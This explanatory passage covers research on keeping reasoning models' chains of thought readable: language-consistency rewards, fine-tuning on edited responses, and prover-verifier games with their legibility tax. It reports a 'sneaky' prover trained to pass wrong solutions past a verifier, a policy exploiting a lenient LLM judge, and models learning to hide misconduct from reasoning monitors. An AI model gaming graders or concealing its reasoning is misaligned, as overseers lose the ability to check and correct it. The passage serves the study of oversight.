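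The lack of a private language is less surprising given how few tokens one would save. Spelling out the names in 1a3orn's passage would shorten it by about 3%, while leaving out one needless check can save hundreds of tokens. A policy can therefore lower its penalty much more by dropping whole passages than by changing how it spells words. This is consistent with the earlier experiments with tight token budgets, in which the models guessed or wrote tersely but didn't develop a private language.

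### Rewarding readable language

DeepSeek trained R1 with a language-consistency reward to make its chain of thought more readable. The reward measured the share of words in the target language, which discouraged the mixing of English and Chinese seen in R1-Zero. DeepSeek reported that this slightly reduced the model's performance.

The lost performance is weak evidence that mixing languages helped the model reason, because any extra reward can favour some responses that are less likely to be correct. 1a3orn also points out that the reward for not mixing languages would penalise a word-for-word copy of a bilingual person's notes, so the loss doesn't imply that R1-Zero had invented a better language.

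A word count is also a poor measure of readability. A phrase such as "disclaim illusions" would earn the full reward because both words are English. The reward doesn't completely prevent language mixing either. In DeepSeek V3.2, which had a similar reward, 1a3orn found a Chinese phrase for "at least" in the middle of English reasoning, where it made sense.

Developers can instead fine-tune a model on clean examples. *Ring-Zero* reports that plain reinforcement learning left its model with poorly structured, repetitive reasoning. The developers had the model answer each question several times, kept the shortest correct response, and had the model remove the parts it judged redundant. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these edited responses and resumed reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model.

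Fine-tuning on the shortest correct response to each question avoids putting a length penalty in the reward, so the policy can't earn reward by cutting its answers short. But it has a similar bias. If one rollout checks its answer and another is right without checking, the developers keep the second. The model then sees few examples of checking, which it might need on other questions. Fine-tuning on reasoning can also make the reasoning harder to read, as may have happened with o3.

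### The legibility tax

A more ambitious approach rewards the model for reasoning that a reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding them only for correctness. The models became accurate, but people with limited time found their solutions hard to evaluate.

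To fix this, the researchers trained two models in alternating rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learned to write solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that did.
3. In the next round, a new verifier trained on solutions from both roles, so it had to learn to spot the tricks.

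Over these rounds, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. However, the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

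The sneaky role shows that a policy can learn to exploit a legibility grader. The errors in its solutions became subtler, and people became worse at spotting them. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately rewarded this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often it would arise by accident. But the LLM judge that accepted "Thought Process:" suggests that a policy can find a grader's weaknesses without being deliberately rewarded for doing so.

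The tax might seem to show that models need unreadable reasoning to get the best results. Kim and Lee's experiment makes that less likely. They trained one model, the solver, only to find correct answers, and a second, the translator, to turn its work into a solution that a verifier could check. Accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
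| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time. If the translator's solutions are as readable as intended, the model didn't need unreadable text to present its answers, though it may have needed such text to find them, since the solver's writing style was unconstrained. Kim and Lee suggest another cause for the tax: the single model had no room to reason before writing its solution.

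Their evidence about readability is limited because they used small models and didn't test the solutions on people, though they noticed that the translator's text became shorter and more structured. They call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the solver's answer, so a faithful translation can leave out how the solver got there. A developer who wants to know what the solver was doing would still have to read its original reasoning, including any padding or gibberish.

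Leaving that original reasoning alone can help keep misconduct visible. OpenAI found in 2025 that training against signs of misconduct in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide the misconduct without stopping it.
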